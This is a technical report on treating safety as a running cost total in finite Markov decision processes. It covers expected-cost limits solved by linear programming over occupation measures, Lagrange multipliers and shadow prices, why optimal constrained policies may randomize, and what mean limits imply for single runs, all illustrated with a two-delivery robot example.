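# Safety as a running total in finite Markov decision processes: expected-cost limits, risk sensitivity and value at risk

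## Finite Markov decision processes and safety as a sum of costs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under chance. At each step, the system is in one of several states, a decision-maker picks an action, and the system moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, name inventory control and telecommunications protocols among its engineering uses. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, builds on the same model. The basic model contains only rewards. To represent safety, researchers commonly add a separate cost for harm at each step and sum these costs over the run. Because the run is random, so is the total, and the designer must still decide which distributions of the total are acceptable.

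### The model and its policies

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state x, transition probabilities p(y | x, a) for moving from x to y under action a, and a reward r(x, a). Safety adds a cost c(x, a), zero or positive, with high cost always bad. The MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions. Two further numbers settle how far the sums run and how heavily the future counts: the horizon T, which is the number of steps and may be infinite, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. The total cost of a run that passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on is

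C = c(x₀, a₀) + γ c(x₁, a₁) + γ² c(x₂, a₂) + …

up to step T − 1, or without end if T is infinite. In the infinite case a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite.

Discounting can also be read as a fixed chance that the process ends at each step. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) use this reading in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* to simplify their notation. If we multiply every transition probability by γ and send the remaining probability, 1 − γ, to an end state with no further costs, the undiscounted total in the new process has the same mean as the discounted total in the original, because step t now occurs with probability γᵗ. The distributions generally differ, however. If a process costs 1 at every step forever and γ = 0.9, its discounted total is exactly 10. With a random ending, the total is the number of steps before the end, which averages 10 but has a standard deviation of about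 9.5. The two readings are therefore interchangeable only for someone who judges safety by the mean.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy, the most general kind, may use everything that has happened so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these may be randomized, meaning that it assigns probabilities to the actions and draws one at random. Feinberg and Shwartz note that authors disagree on whether a stationary policy can be randomized. In this report it can. A starting state and a policy together determine the probability of every possible run, and therefore the probability distribution of C.

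### Why expected cost is easy

Suppose that the only aim is to make the mean of C small. Write Vₜ(x) for the lowest expected cost from time t onward, starting in state x and counting from that moment. After the last step nothing remains to pay, so V is zero there. At every earlier step,

Vₜ(x) = min over a of [ c(x, a) + γ Σ p(y | x, a) Vₜ₊₁(y) ],

where the sum runs over the next states y. This is the Bellman recursion, after Richard Bellman, who developed the method of dynamic programming in the 1950s. One starts at the end, works backward, and notes the minimizing action in each state along the way. The saving is enormous. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps there are 5 to the power 5,000 deterministic Markov policies, while the recursion needs about 2.5 million multiplications.

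The planner can settle each state separately, before knowing how earlier choices will turn out, because the mean of a sum splits over steps. Gerard, Chancelier and colleagues (2016) state this property in *Abstract Time Consistency and Decompostion*: the expectation of a whole sum equals the expectation of the costs up to time t plus the conditional expectation, given what has happened by then, of the costs still to come. Costs already incurred are a constant, so they cannot change which continuation is best. Replacing the continuation in some state with one that has a lower mean also cannot raise the overall mean, whatever the probability of reaching that state.

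For an infinite horizon with discounting, V no longer depends on the time index and solves an equation with V on both sides. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2024), in *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria*, describe two standard ways to solve this equation for rewards, and both also work for costs. Value iteration starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side; each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Policy iteration computes the exact value of a stationary policy, uses that value to improve the action in each state, and repeats. Both methods produce a stationary policy that needs no randomization or memory.

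Using memory cannot improve the mean of C. For any policy, however much of the past it uses, there is a randomized Markov policy that gives each state-action pair the same probability at each time, a result that Feinberg and Shwartz call the Derman–Strauch theorem. The mean of C depends only on these probabilities. Its full distribution also depends on how the states and actions at different times in a run are related.

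### Plans that survive reconsideration

A policy that solves the Bellman recursion is time consistent, which means that it is optimal at the start and remains optimal when the decision-maker reconsiders it later under the same criterion. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) defines this precisely by requiring that the decision rules from any time t onward be optimal for the problem that starts at t, from every possible starting state, including states the policy would have avoided. The policy meets this requirement because the recursion finds the best action in every state at every time.

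The term has a second meaning in the theory of risk measures. *Building up time-consistency for risk measures and dynamic optimization* explains that it describes successive evaluations of the same stream of costs: roughly, if one stream will look riskier than another tomorrow in every case, it should not look safer today. This is a property of the risk measure, whereas the term refers here to a property of plans. The two ideas are connected in dynamic programming.

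Whether a plan remains optimal as time passes also depends on the information it uses. *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, an earlier paper by Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), illustrates this with the management of a stock. A manager who commits to a fixed list of future decisions will want to change it as soon as a disturbance leaves the stock at an unexpected level. The manager can avoid this by choosing a rule that gives a decision for each stock level. The paper also shows that a constraint on the probability or expectation of some final outcome breaks time consistency even for such rules, unless the state carries additional information.

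Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel give a small example in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* that the backward recursion cannot solve. The process moves from state 1 to state 2 or state 3, and then ends with a return of −1, +1 or +10. The agent maximizes the mean return, provided that the return is positive with probability at least 0.5. The best deterministic policy has a mean of 1.12 and a positive return with probability 0.52. The best randomized policy mixes the two actions in state 3 in the ratio 5 to 7, which raises the mean to 1.32 and lowers the probability of a positive return to exactly 0.5. This ratio cannot be calculated from state 3 alone. The limit applies to all runs together, so the risk allowed in state 3 depends on how often the process gets there and on what the agent does in state 2. A backward recursion has to choose the actions in state 3 before it has determined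 either.

Defourny and colleagues count this against such criteria as well as against the recursion. They find it paradoxical that an agent that knows it is in state 3 lets its choice depend on state 2, which can no longer occur. The objection has force for a decision-maker who can replan during a run, but less for an operator who must approve a policy before the first run and answer for all the runs, because the operator has to consider runs that reach state 2 as well as those that reach state 3.

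### What the additive assumption says

Treating safety as a running total means assuming that there is a function c of the state and the action such that the safety of a run depends only on the sum C. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning starts from this assumption. In *AlwaysSafe*, for instance, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) describe a framework in which an agent faces an MDP with separate reward and cost functions, and does not know either function or the transition probabilities in advance.

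Treating safety as a sum of costs assumes that harm at a step depends only on the state and action at that step, and that harms add. The first assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the modeller can include anything relevant from the past in the state, though this increases the number of states. The second is more restrictive. It makes ten scrapes at a cost of 1 each exactly as bad as one crash at a cost of 10, whether the harms are clustered or spread out, and whether they come before or after the task is done. Discounting makes later harms count for less, so with γ = 0.99, an accident at step 100 counts for about 37% of the same accident at step 0. This is reasonable if the run might well have ended by then, but hard to justify if the run is certain to continue.

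A cost that depends only on the state and the action can also misrepresent accidents, because the same action in the same state sometimes does harm and sometimes does not. One way to handle this is to use the average, so that an action with a 10% chance of a crash costing 10 gets a cost of 1. This gives the right mean for C but badly distorts its distribution, because it replaces a chance of a large cost with a fixed small one. To keep the distribution, the model must represent the accident as an event, either through a cost that also depends on the next state, as in the formulation of Defourny and colleagues, or through a separate state for the damaged system in which the cost is incurred.

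### Two deliveries

The following MDP is small enough to work out by hand. A robot has two deliveries to make, and for each it chooses between a detour and a shortcut. The detour earns a reward of 1 and carries no risk. The shortcut earns a reward of 2, but each time it has an independent probability of 0.1 of causing an accident with a cost of 10. Rewards and costs are not discounted.

The robot starts in the state "first delivery". Its choice takes it to one of two arrival states, "intact" at cost 0 or "damaged" at cost 10. From either one it moves to "second delivery", where the same thing happens again before the run ends. The state "second delivery" is the same whether or not the first trip went wrong. To take an earlier accident into account, the robot must therefore use its history, or the state must include the cost so far.

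For a fixed policy of taking the shortcut on both deliveries, the recursion gives an expected cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1 from "second delivery". From "first delivery" the expected cost is 2, which is 1 for the first trip plus 1 for the second. The cost distribution depends on the number of accidents, which is zero with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, two with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and one with the remaining probability of 0.18.

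| Shortcuts taken | Mean reward | Probability that C = 0 | Probability that C = 10 | Probability that C = 20 | Mean of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 2 |

Each extra shortcut raises the probability of at least one accident and never lowers the probability of two, so any sensible rule will rank these three policies as safer the fewer shortcuts they take. The table does not show whether a given policy is safe enough for the reward it brings.

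If the robot randomizes, even the ranking is open to dispute. Suppose it tosses a fair coin before each delivery and takes the shortcut on heads. Its mean reward is 3 and its mean cost is 1, the same as for one planned shortcut. If it instead tosses the coin once, before the first delivery, and makes the same choice for both, the means are still 3 and 1, and the probability of a shortcut at each delivery is still one half. But the three distributions differ. The probability of no accidents is 0.9 with one planned shortcut, 0.9025 with two tosses and 0.905 with a single toss. The probability of two accidents also rises, from 0 to 0.0025 to 0.005. The single toss is therefore the safest of the three for someone who wants to avoid any accident, and the most dangerous for someone who could absorb one accident but not two.

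### Rules for judging the total

Working out the distribution of C for a given policy is not the hard part. One can simulate many runs and count. For a stationary policy π that does not randomize, one can also use a recursion that Defourny and colleagues give for rewards and that reads the same for costs. If Fₓ(z) is the probability that C is at most z when the run starts in x, then

Fₓ(z) = Σ p(y | x, π(x)) F_y( (z − c(x, π(x))) / γ ).

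For the total cost to stay within the allowance z, the costs of the rest of the run must not exceed what is left of z after the first cost, rescaled for discounting. Choosing among policies is difficult because distributions have no natural order. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with two lotteries, one that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and one that pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, but they say most people take the certain 50. Expressed as costs, the first lottery becomes a 1-in-20 chance of losing 1,000 and the second a certain loss of 50.

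A few rules for comparing distributions dominate the literature, and each reduces a distribution to a number or a verdict. An expected-cost limit caps the mean of C, and the best policy under it can be found by solving a linear program over occupation measures, which are the expected numbers of times that a policy takes each action in each state. Entropic risk replaces C with the certain cost that someone with an exponential utility would find equally bad, so large totals count more than in proportion to their size. Nested risk applies a risk measure at every step to the risk of what follows, instead of once to the total. Value at risk is a quantile, the smallest total that a run stays within with a chosen probability. Conditional value at risk is the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

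These rules entered the theory of MDPs at different times. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, the first work on risk-sensitive MDPs was Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), which used exponential utility, with value iteration for finite-length processes and policy iteration for infinite ones. Feinberg and Shwartz write that most research on MDPs centred on optimality equations for a single objective until the early 1980s, and that problems with several criteria became prominent afterwards. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave a unified treatment of minimizing one expected cost under limits on others. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) introduced risk measures that work step by step and derived Bellman-like equations for them. Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk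 Criteria* (2011) showed that minimizing the conditional value at risk of the total discounted cost reduces to an ordinary MDP with an extended state. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) is a recent example of continuing work on quantiles.

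## Limits on expected cost

The simplest way to turn a running total of harm into a requirement is to cap its mean. Altman studies MDPs with such caps under the name of constrained MDPs, for engineering objectives such as short delays and high throughput. For safety, the controller maximizes the task reward and the caps fall on harm:

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₖ(xₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K.

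The sums are over the steps t, and the expectation is over runs whose first state is drawn from a given distribution μ. Each kind of harm, such as collisions or battery wear, has its own step cost cₖ and limit dₖ. If there is only one kind, the mean of C must be at most d. Policies may depend on the past or randomize, and a policy is feasible if it meets every limit.

The Bellman recursion cannot solve this problem directly because how much cost is acceptable in one state depends on what the policy does in the others, as the example of Defourny and colleagues showed. Instead, the planner chooses how often each action should occur in each state, for all states at once, and then works out the policy from these frequencies.

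### Occupation measures

The occupation measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state x:

ρ(x, a) = Σ γᵗ P(xₜ = x, aₜ = a).

Over all states and actions, these numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted visits total 10 when γ = 0.9. Some authors multiply ρ by 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) does this, and the only effect is that the limits shrink by the same factor.

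The mean reward at step t is the sum over states and actions of P(xₜ = x, aₜ = a) r(x, a). Weighting by γᵗ and adding over t gives

E[ Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ) ] = Σ ρ(x, a) r(x, a),

and the same calculation works for every cost. Reward and costs are therefore linear in ρ: each is a weighted sum of the visit counts, with fixed weights. They are not linear in the action probabilities of the policy. The contribution of an action in state x is its probability there times the chance of reaching x, and that chance depends on the probabilities in other states, so the unknowns multiply one another.

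Not every table of nonnegative numbers is the occupation measure of some policy. Visits have to come from somewhere. A visit to state y either happens at step 0, with probability μ(y), or follows a visit to some state x one step earlier, after which action a led to y with probability p(y | x, a). The later visit carries one more factor of γ than the earlier one. Adding up both sources gives one equation for each state y:

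Σₐ ρ(y, a) = μ(y) + γ Σ p(y | x, a) ρ(x, a),

where the sum on the right runs over all states x and actions a. These are the flow equations. They resemble the balance of water in a network of pipes, with μ as the inflow and a fraction 1 − γ leaking away at every step.

The flow equations are also sufficient. Take any nonnegative ρ that satisfies them and define a stationary policy by

π(a | x) = ρ(x, a) / Σ_b ρ(x, b),

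with an arbitrary choice in states where the denominator is zero, since the policy never gets there. Write n(x) for the denominator, the total number of visits to x. The flow equations then become n = μ + γ n P, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. For γ below 1 this linear system has exactly one solution. The true visit counts of π solve it as well, so they must equal n, and ρ is the occupation measure of π.

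*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this argument to show that stationary policies suffice. From the ρ of any policy, however much history it uses, one can read off a stationary policy with the same ρ, and therefore the same mean reward and mean costs. The replacement policy in the Derman–Strauch theorem could still depend on the time. This one does not, but it reproduces only the discounted visit counts, not the probabilities at each step. The counts are enough for limits on means, which depend on nothing else.

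### The linear program

The constrained problem now becomes a linear program, the maximization of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities:

maximize Σ ρ(x, a) r(x, a)

subject to

Σₐ ρ(y, a) − γ Σ p(y | x, a) ρ(x, a) = μ(y) for every state y,

Σ ρ(x, a) cₖ(x, a) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K,

ρ(x, a) ≥ 0 for every x and a.

With 100 states and 5 actions, the linear program has 500 unknowns, 100 flow equations and one further inequality per limit, which is small for standard software. If no policy meets the limits, the solver reports that the program has no solution. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* explain that ordinary MDPs can also be solved by linear programming, as well as by value and policy iteration, and that one benefit of the linear program is that constraints are easy to add. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*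 (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) traces the wider method of optimizing over the set of occupation measures to work by Borkar and describes it as especially fruitful for constrained problems.

Dividing as above turns the solution into a policy. If the solver returns ρ(x, left) = 3 and ρ(x, right) = 1, the policy goes left in state x with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

The program includes the starting distribution, and its answer can depend on it. An ordinary MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, but under limits there may be no such policy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses this problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, L and R, in which only the first step counts and the mean safety score must be at least 0. A run that starts in R receives a reward of 1 and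 a safety score of 1. In L, staying gives 0 for both, while moving to R gives a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. Positive scores from runs that start in R can therefore offset negative scores from runs that start in L. If every run starts in L, the robot must always stay there. If two thirds of the runs start in L, it can move in half of those, and if only half start there, it can always move.

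The other feature is the shared discount factor. A designer may well want to discount rewards but count a late accident as fully as an early one. Each discount factor then has its own visit counts, so a single ρ no longer covers both. The blog post cites a theorem by Feinberg from 2000 showing that, with m states and 2m − 1 constraints that all have different discount factors, even checking whether the limits are compatible is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large instances.

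### Why the best policy may toss a coin

In the two-delivery example there is no discounting, but the run ends after the second delivery, so all visit counts are finite and the flow equations hold with γ = 1. Let u₁ and u₂ be the expected numbers of shortcuts on the first and the second delivery. The robot faces each delivery exactly once, so the numbers of detours are 1 − u₁ and 1 − u₂, and the expected visits to the "damaged" states are 0.1u₁ and 0.1u₂. The mean reward is 2 + u₁ + u₂. The mean cost is 10 × 0.1 × (u₁ + u₂), or simply u₁ + u₂. If the operator sets a limit of 1.5, the linear program reduces to

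maximize 2 + u₁ + u₂ subject to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.5, with u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1.

The maximum is 3.5, with 1.5 expected shortcuts. One way to reach it is to take the shortcut on the first delivery and toss a fair coin to decide whether to take it on the second. A deterministic policy that ignores the past can only take zero, one or two shortcuts. Two shortcuts exceed the limit, and one earns 3 but leaves a third of the allowed cost unused.

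Plotting the possible pairs (u₁, u₂) shows why the coin is needed. The pairs fill a square whose four corners are the deterministic policies. The limit cuts off the corner (1, 1) and creates two new corners, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), each on an edge between two deterministic policies. A linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie with it. Here, every point on the edge between the new corners is optimal. The general case works the same way. The corners of the set of occupation measures are those of the deterministic stationary policies, as *Linear programming formulation* explains, so an MDP without limits always has a deterministic optimum. Each limit cuts off part of this set, which can leave the best point partway along an edge.

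A policy under K limits never needs to randomize in more than K states. A corner of a linear program has at most as many positive entries as there are equations and inequalities, not counting the sign conditions, which makes N + K for N states and K limits. If the policy visits all N states, each needs at least one positive entry, for the action taken there. This leaves at most K entries, each for an additional action in a state that already has one. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for discounted problems with infinitely many states, and *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves it for long-run averages. In the delivery example the bound is 1, and both new corners attain it. Taking each shortcut with probability 0.75 also earns 3.5, but it randomizes in two states when one is enough.

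Even if the number of randomizing states is bounded, a stationary policy can randomize infinitely often, because it tosses a coin every time it returns to one of those states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal policy instead stops randomizing after a finite number of steps and is deterministic and stationary from then on. This policy has at most K extra actions due to randomization and at most K due to changes of rule over time.

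One can also choose a deterministic policy at random before the run and follow it throughout. Piunovskiy and Zhang show that a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is enough, even for undiscounted totals under mild conditions. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study when the occupation measure of a randomized policy is a mixture of those of simpler policies. With discounting, it always is.

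These ways of randomizing have the same ρ, so they are identical in the linear program, but they can give C different distributions, as one coin toss and two did.

### Multipliers and the price of safety

Another approach to the constrained problem moves the limits into the objective. Give each limit a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and charge the policy λₖ for every unit by which its mean cost exceeds dₖ, crediting it at the same rate for every unit below. Writing R(π) and Cₖ(π) for the mean reward and mean costs of a policy π, this gives the Lagrangian

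L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ).

For fixed nonnegative multipliers, maximizing L over policies is an ordinary MDP with step reward r − Σ λₖcₖ, so the Bellman recursion can solve it. Let D(λ) be the maximum. For a feasible policy, the multiplier terms in L add zero or more to R(π), so its Lagrangian is at least R(π). D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on R(π) for every feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this bound.

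The dual problem is also a linear program. The optimal value function of an ordinary MDP with rewards is the smallest V that satisfies the Bellman inequality for every action, so one can minimize over V and λ together:

minimize Σ μ(x) V(x) + Σ λₖ dₖ

subject to

V(x) ≥ r(x, a) − Σ λₖ cₖ(x, a) + γ Σ p(y | x, a) V(y) for every x and a,

λₖ ≥ 0 for k = 1, …, K.

The dual program has one unknown for each state and each limit, and one inequality for each state-action pair. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same optimal value whenever some policy is feasible, so the lowest bound is exact. This property, called strong duality, holds because R and Cₖ are linear in ρ. It is not obvious from the original problem, because they are not linear in the action probabilities. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) shows that strong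 duality also holds for countably many states under suitable conditions.

Much of the literature also assumes the Slater condition, which requires some policy to satisfy every limit with room to spare. In a finite MDP strong duality does not depend on it, but the size of the multipliers does. Suppose there is one limit, and a policy with mean reward R₀ stays below it by a margin s. At the optimal multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian of this policy is at least R₀ + λ*s, and it cannot exceed the optimal reward R*. Hence

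λ* ≤ (R* − R₀) / s.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) derives strong duality and an explicit bound of this kind, and uses them to justify an algorithm that alternately updates the policy and the multiplier. Such algorithms need an upper bound on how large the multiplier might have to be. Without the Slater condition, the optimal multipliers may have no upper bound. For example, if the operator of the delivery robot sets the limit at 0, two detours are the only feasible choice, and every multiplier from 1 upward is optimal.

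The optimal multiplier λ* relates changes in the limit to changes in the optimal reward. If the operator changes the limit from d to d′, D(λ*) becomes R* + λ*(d′ − d), which is still an upper bound on the reward. Each unit of loosening can therefore gain at most λ* in reward, and each unit of tightening loses at least λ*. For small changes, the optimal reward changes by exactly λ* per unit, except at limits where this rate jumps. Economists call the rate, which is the derivative of the optimal value with respect to the limit, a shadow price. Here it measures the reward given up per unit reduction in expected cost. The shadow price is zero if the best policy would meet the limit anyway.

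In the delivery example, the penalized reward is 2 + (1 − λ)(u₁ + u₂), so the values of u₁ and u₂ that maximize it depend on whether λ is below, equal to or above 1.

| Multiplier λ | Best policy for the penalized reward | Mean reward | Mean cost | Bound D(λ) at limit 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Two shortcuts | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 1 | Every policy | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | Two detours | 2 | 0 | 4.25 |

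The bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals the true optimum of 3.5. The Slater argument also gives λ* ≤ 1, because two detours earn 2 and leave a margin of 1.5, and (3.5 − 2)/1.5 = 1. An accident has a cost of 10, so an operator who chooses the limit of 1.5 in effect gives up 10 units of reward for each accident avoided at the margin.

### Total and average cost

If the sums are undiscounted and the horizon is infinite, visit counts can be infinite. The flow equations with γ = 1 then also have solutions that no policy produces, such as a circulation around a loop of states that no run ever enters. The usual remedy is to assume that every policy reaches a cost-free end state in finite expected time. Piunovskiy and Zhang note that discounting is a special case, since one can treat it as a fixed chance of ending at each step.

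*Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the linear program to models where a run might never end, provided that all step costs are strictly positive. Any policy that risks an endless run then has infinite expected cost, so no separate assumption is needed to exclude it. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints*, require neither a guaranteed end nor nonnegative costs. Under technical conditions, they show that if the linear program has an optimal solution, some randomized stationary policy is optimal for the MDP and attains the same value.

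For a system that runs indefinitely, the designer may prefer to limit the average cost per step. The occupation measure then becomes the long-run fraction of time spent on each state-action pair, as in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020). The fractions add up to 1, and the flow equations lose both γ and μ:

Σₐ ρ(y, a) = Σ p(y | x, a) ρ(x, a).

The paper can omit the starting distribution because it assumes a unichain model, in which every deterministic stationary policy eventually leads to a single group of recurring states. Without this assumption, the long-run average may depend on the starting state. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality for a broader class, in which the controller can get from any recurring state to any other under some policy, though not under all. The theorem does not require the Slater condition,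 which is needed only to bound the multiplier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses the condition for the same purpose.

### Is a limit just a penalty?

One could read strong duality as showing that a cost limit is just a penalty whose size the designer has not yet worked out, if the right multiplier turns the constrained MDP into an ordinary MDP with reward r − λ*c. This reading would fit the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal.

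The delivery example is a counterexample. With any penalty below 1 per unit of cost, the robot takes both shortcuts and breaks the limit. With any penalty above 1, it takes neither and forgoes 1.5 units of reward that the limit allows. At exactly 1, the correct value of λ*, all policies tie, including the unsafe ones, so knowing λ* doesn't help to choose a policy.

Such a tie occurs whenever no deterministic stationary policy is optimal under the limit. The penalized problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic stationary optimum. At λ*, this policy must tie with the randomized optimum, and so must every mixture of the two. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the optimal multiplier is sufficient the "scalarization fallacy" and compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every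 strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent no way to gain by changing. In the delivery example, a policy with a mean cost of 2 ties at λ = 1 but does worse if λ rises, and one with a mean cost of 0 does worse if λ falls. At a mean cost of 1.5, the Lagrangian is 3.5 for every λ.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues find the same difficulty in a patrol task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent moves between a base and two regions, must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise be at the base as much as possible. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step solves the task, but no fixed bonuses for time in the regions single out this solution. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and too little time in at least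 one region; if one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever; if both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) makes the general point that no reward that depends only on state and action can express every goal in a class that includes constrained MDPs.

Penalties can still be used to find the optimal policy. It is always among the policies that tie at λ*, so only a tie-breaking rule is missing. One simple rule is to solve the MDP with a penalty slightly below λ*, which gives a policy that exceeds the limit, and again with one slightly above, which gives a policy that stays under it, and then mix the two so that the mean cost is exactly d. For the robot, that means two shortcuts in three quarters of the runs and two detours in the rest. Alternatively, one can adjust λ after each run or batch of runs, raising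 it in proportion to the excess over the limit or lowering it in proportion to the shortfall. Suppose the step is 0.2 times the difference between the mean cost of the current policy and 1.5, and the robot takes the shortcuts when there is a tie. Starting from 0, λ rises by 0.1 at a time until it reaches 1.1, drops to 0.8, and then repeats the cycle 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1. In this cycle the robot takes both shortcuts in three out of four rounds, so its cost averages 1.5 and its reward 3.5.

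Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this holds generally for long-run averages, given a Slater condition and unbiased cost estimates. The run meets the limits with probability one, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They also warn that one cannot stop the procedure and keep the latest policy, since the robot would then take either two shortcuts or two detours. The multiplier has to keep changing during operation because it records how far past costs have been above or below the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests instead changing the policy gradually and letting the multiplier react much faster. In its one-state simulation, the slower of the two converges and the other keeps oscillating. According to the post, most papers with two speeds have them the wrong way round, though it acknowledges that the proposed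 method lacked a complete analysis.

These repairs work, but each one supplements the penalty with the limit d, which it uses in the mixing weights, in the update rule, or as the target that the policy settles on. The deflationary view therefore holds for the optimal value but not for the policy.

Even if ties never occurred, penalties and limits would also differ in practice. A penalty fixes the multiplier on cost and lets the amount of cost vary, whereas a limit fixes the amount and lets the multiplier vary. If the reward for a shortcut rises from 2 to 3, a robot with a fixed multiplier of 1 takes both shortcuts and its mean cost rises to 2. Under the limit, the mean cost stays at 1.5 and the multiplier rises to 2. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this case for deep learning. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters must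 equal zero. Finding a suitable penalty takes seven full training runs, while a method that adapts the multiplier needs one. They also stress accountability, because anyone can check a stated limit and relaxing it is a visible decision, while lowering a penalty multiplier can pass for routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues show that in non-convex problems the constrained solution may not be optimal for any penalty. This part of their argument does not carry over to finite MDPs, because strong duality rules it out once randomized policies are available. The tie remains because the problem is linear, whereas in the strictly convex problems they discuss, the right penalty has a unique solution.

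The best defence of penalties concerns what the designer wants, not how to compute it. If avoiding an accident is worth exactly 10 units of reward to the designer, all policies in the delivery example are equally good, and the tie at λ = 1 is correct. For this designer the limit is arbitrary and can lead to foolish choices. Suppose the shortcut earned 1.01 instead of 2. Under the limit of 1.5, the robot would still take one and a half shortcuts on average, accepting 0.15 accidents per run for a gain of 0.015, because the constrained problem does not penalise harm below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues likewise accept that penalties may suit quantities that are a matter of preference and not a firm requirement. The designer should use a penalty when the value of avoiding harm is known, but only a limit can express a tolerable level fixed by a regulator or an operator. The linear program can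 include both, with r − λ₀c as the objective for a chosen penalty weight λ₀ and the limit d as a constraint. The robot then takes a shortcut only if the gain is worth the risk and the expected cost stays within d.

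## What an expected-cost limit leaves open: single runs, replanning and learning

The linear program finds the best policy under a limit on the mean of C if the designer knows the transition probabilities, accepts randomization and follows the policy until the run ends. Even then, the limit applies only to the average over runs, and C can be far higher in a single run.

### What the limit implies for a single run

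A limit on the mean restricts bad outcomes only because costs are never negative. Runs with a total of z or more contribute at least z × P(C ≥ z) to the mean, and no other run can offset this with a negative total. Hence

P(C ≥ z) ≤ E[C] / z ≤ d / z.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative total cost with a mean of at most d reaches z or more with probability at most d/z. No stronger bound follows from the mean alone, because a total that equals z with probability d/z and is otherwise 0 has a mean of d. A limit of 1.5 therefore permits a harm of 1,500 in one run out of a thousand.

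In the two-delivery example with a limit of 1.5, one optimal policy has the robot take the first shortcut and toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the second. The robot avoids accidents with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so it has at least one with probability 0.145. Markov's inequality gives a close upper bound of 0.15, but its bound for two accidents is 0.075, while the true probability is 0.005. Under another optimal policy, the robot takes the second shortcut only if the first trip went well, and then with probability 5/9. It never has two accidents, and its probability of having one equals the Markov bound of 0.15. The mean reward and mean cost are again 3.5 and 1.5, so the linear program does not distinguish between the two policies.

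Now suppose the operator rules out coin tosses but lets the robot remember how the first trip went. The best policy is to take the first shortcut, and to take the second only if the first ended in an accident. This earns 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.1 at a mean cost of 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. The more natural rule, to stop taking shortcuts after an accident, earns 3.9 but has a mean cost of 1.9, which is over the limit.

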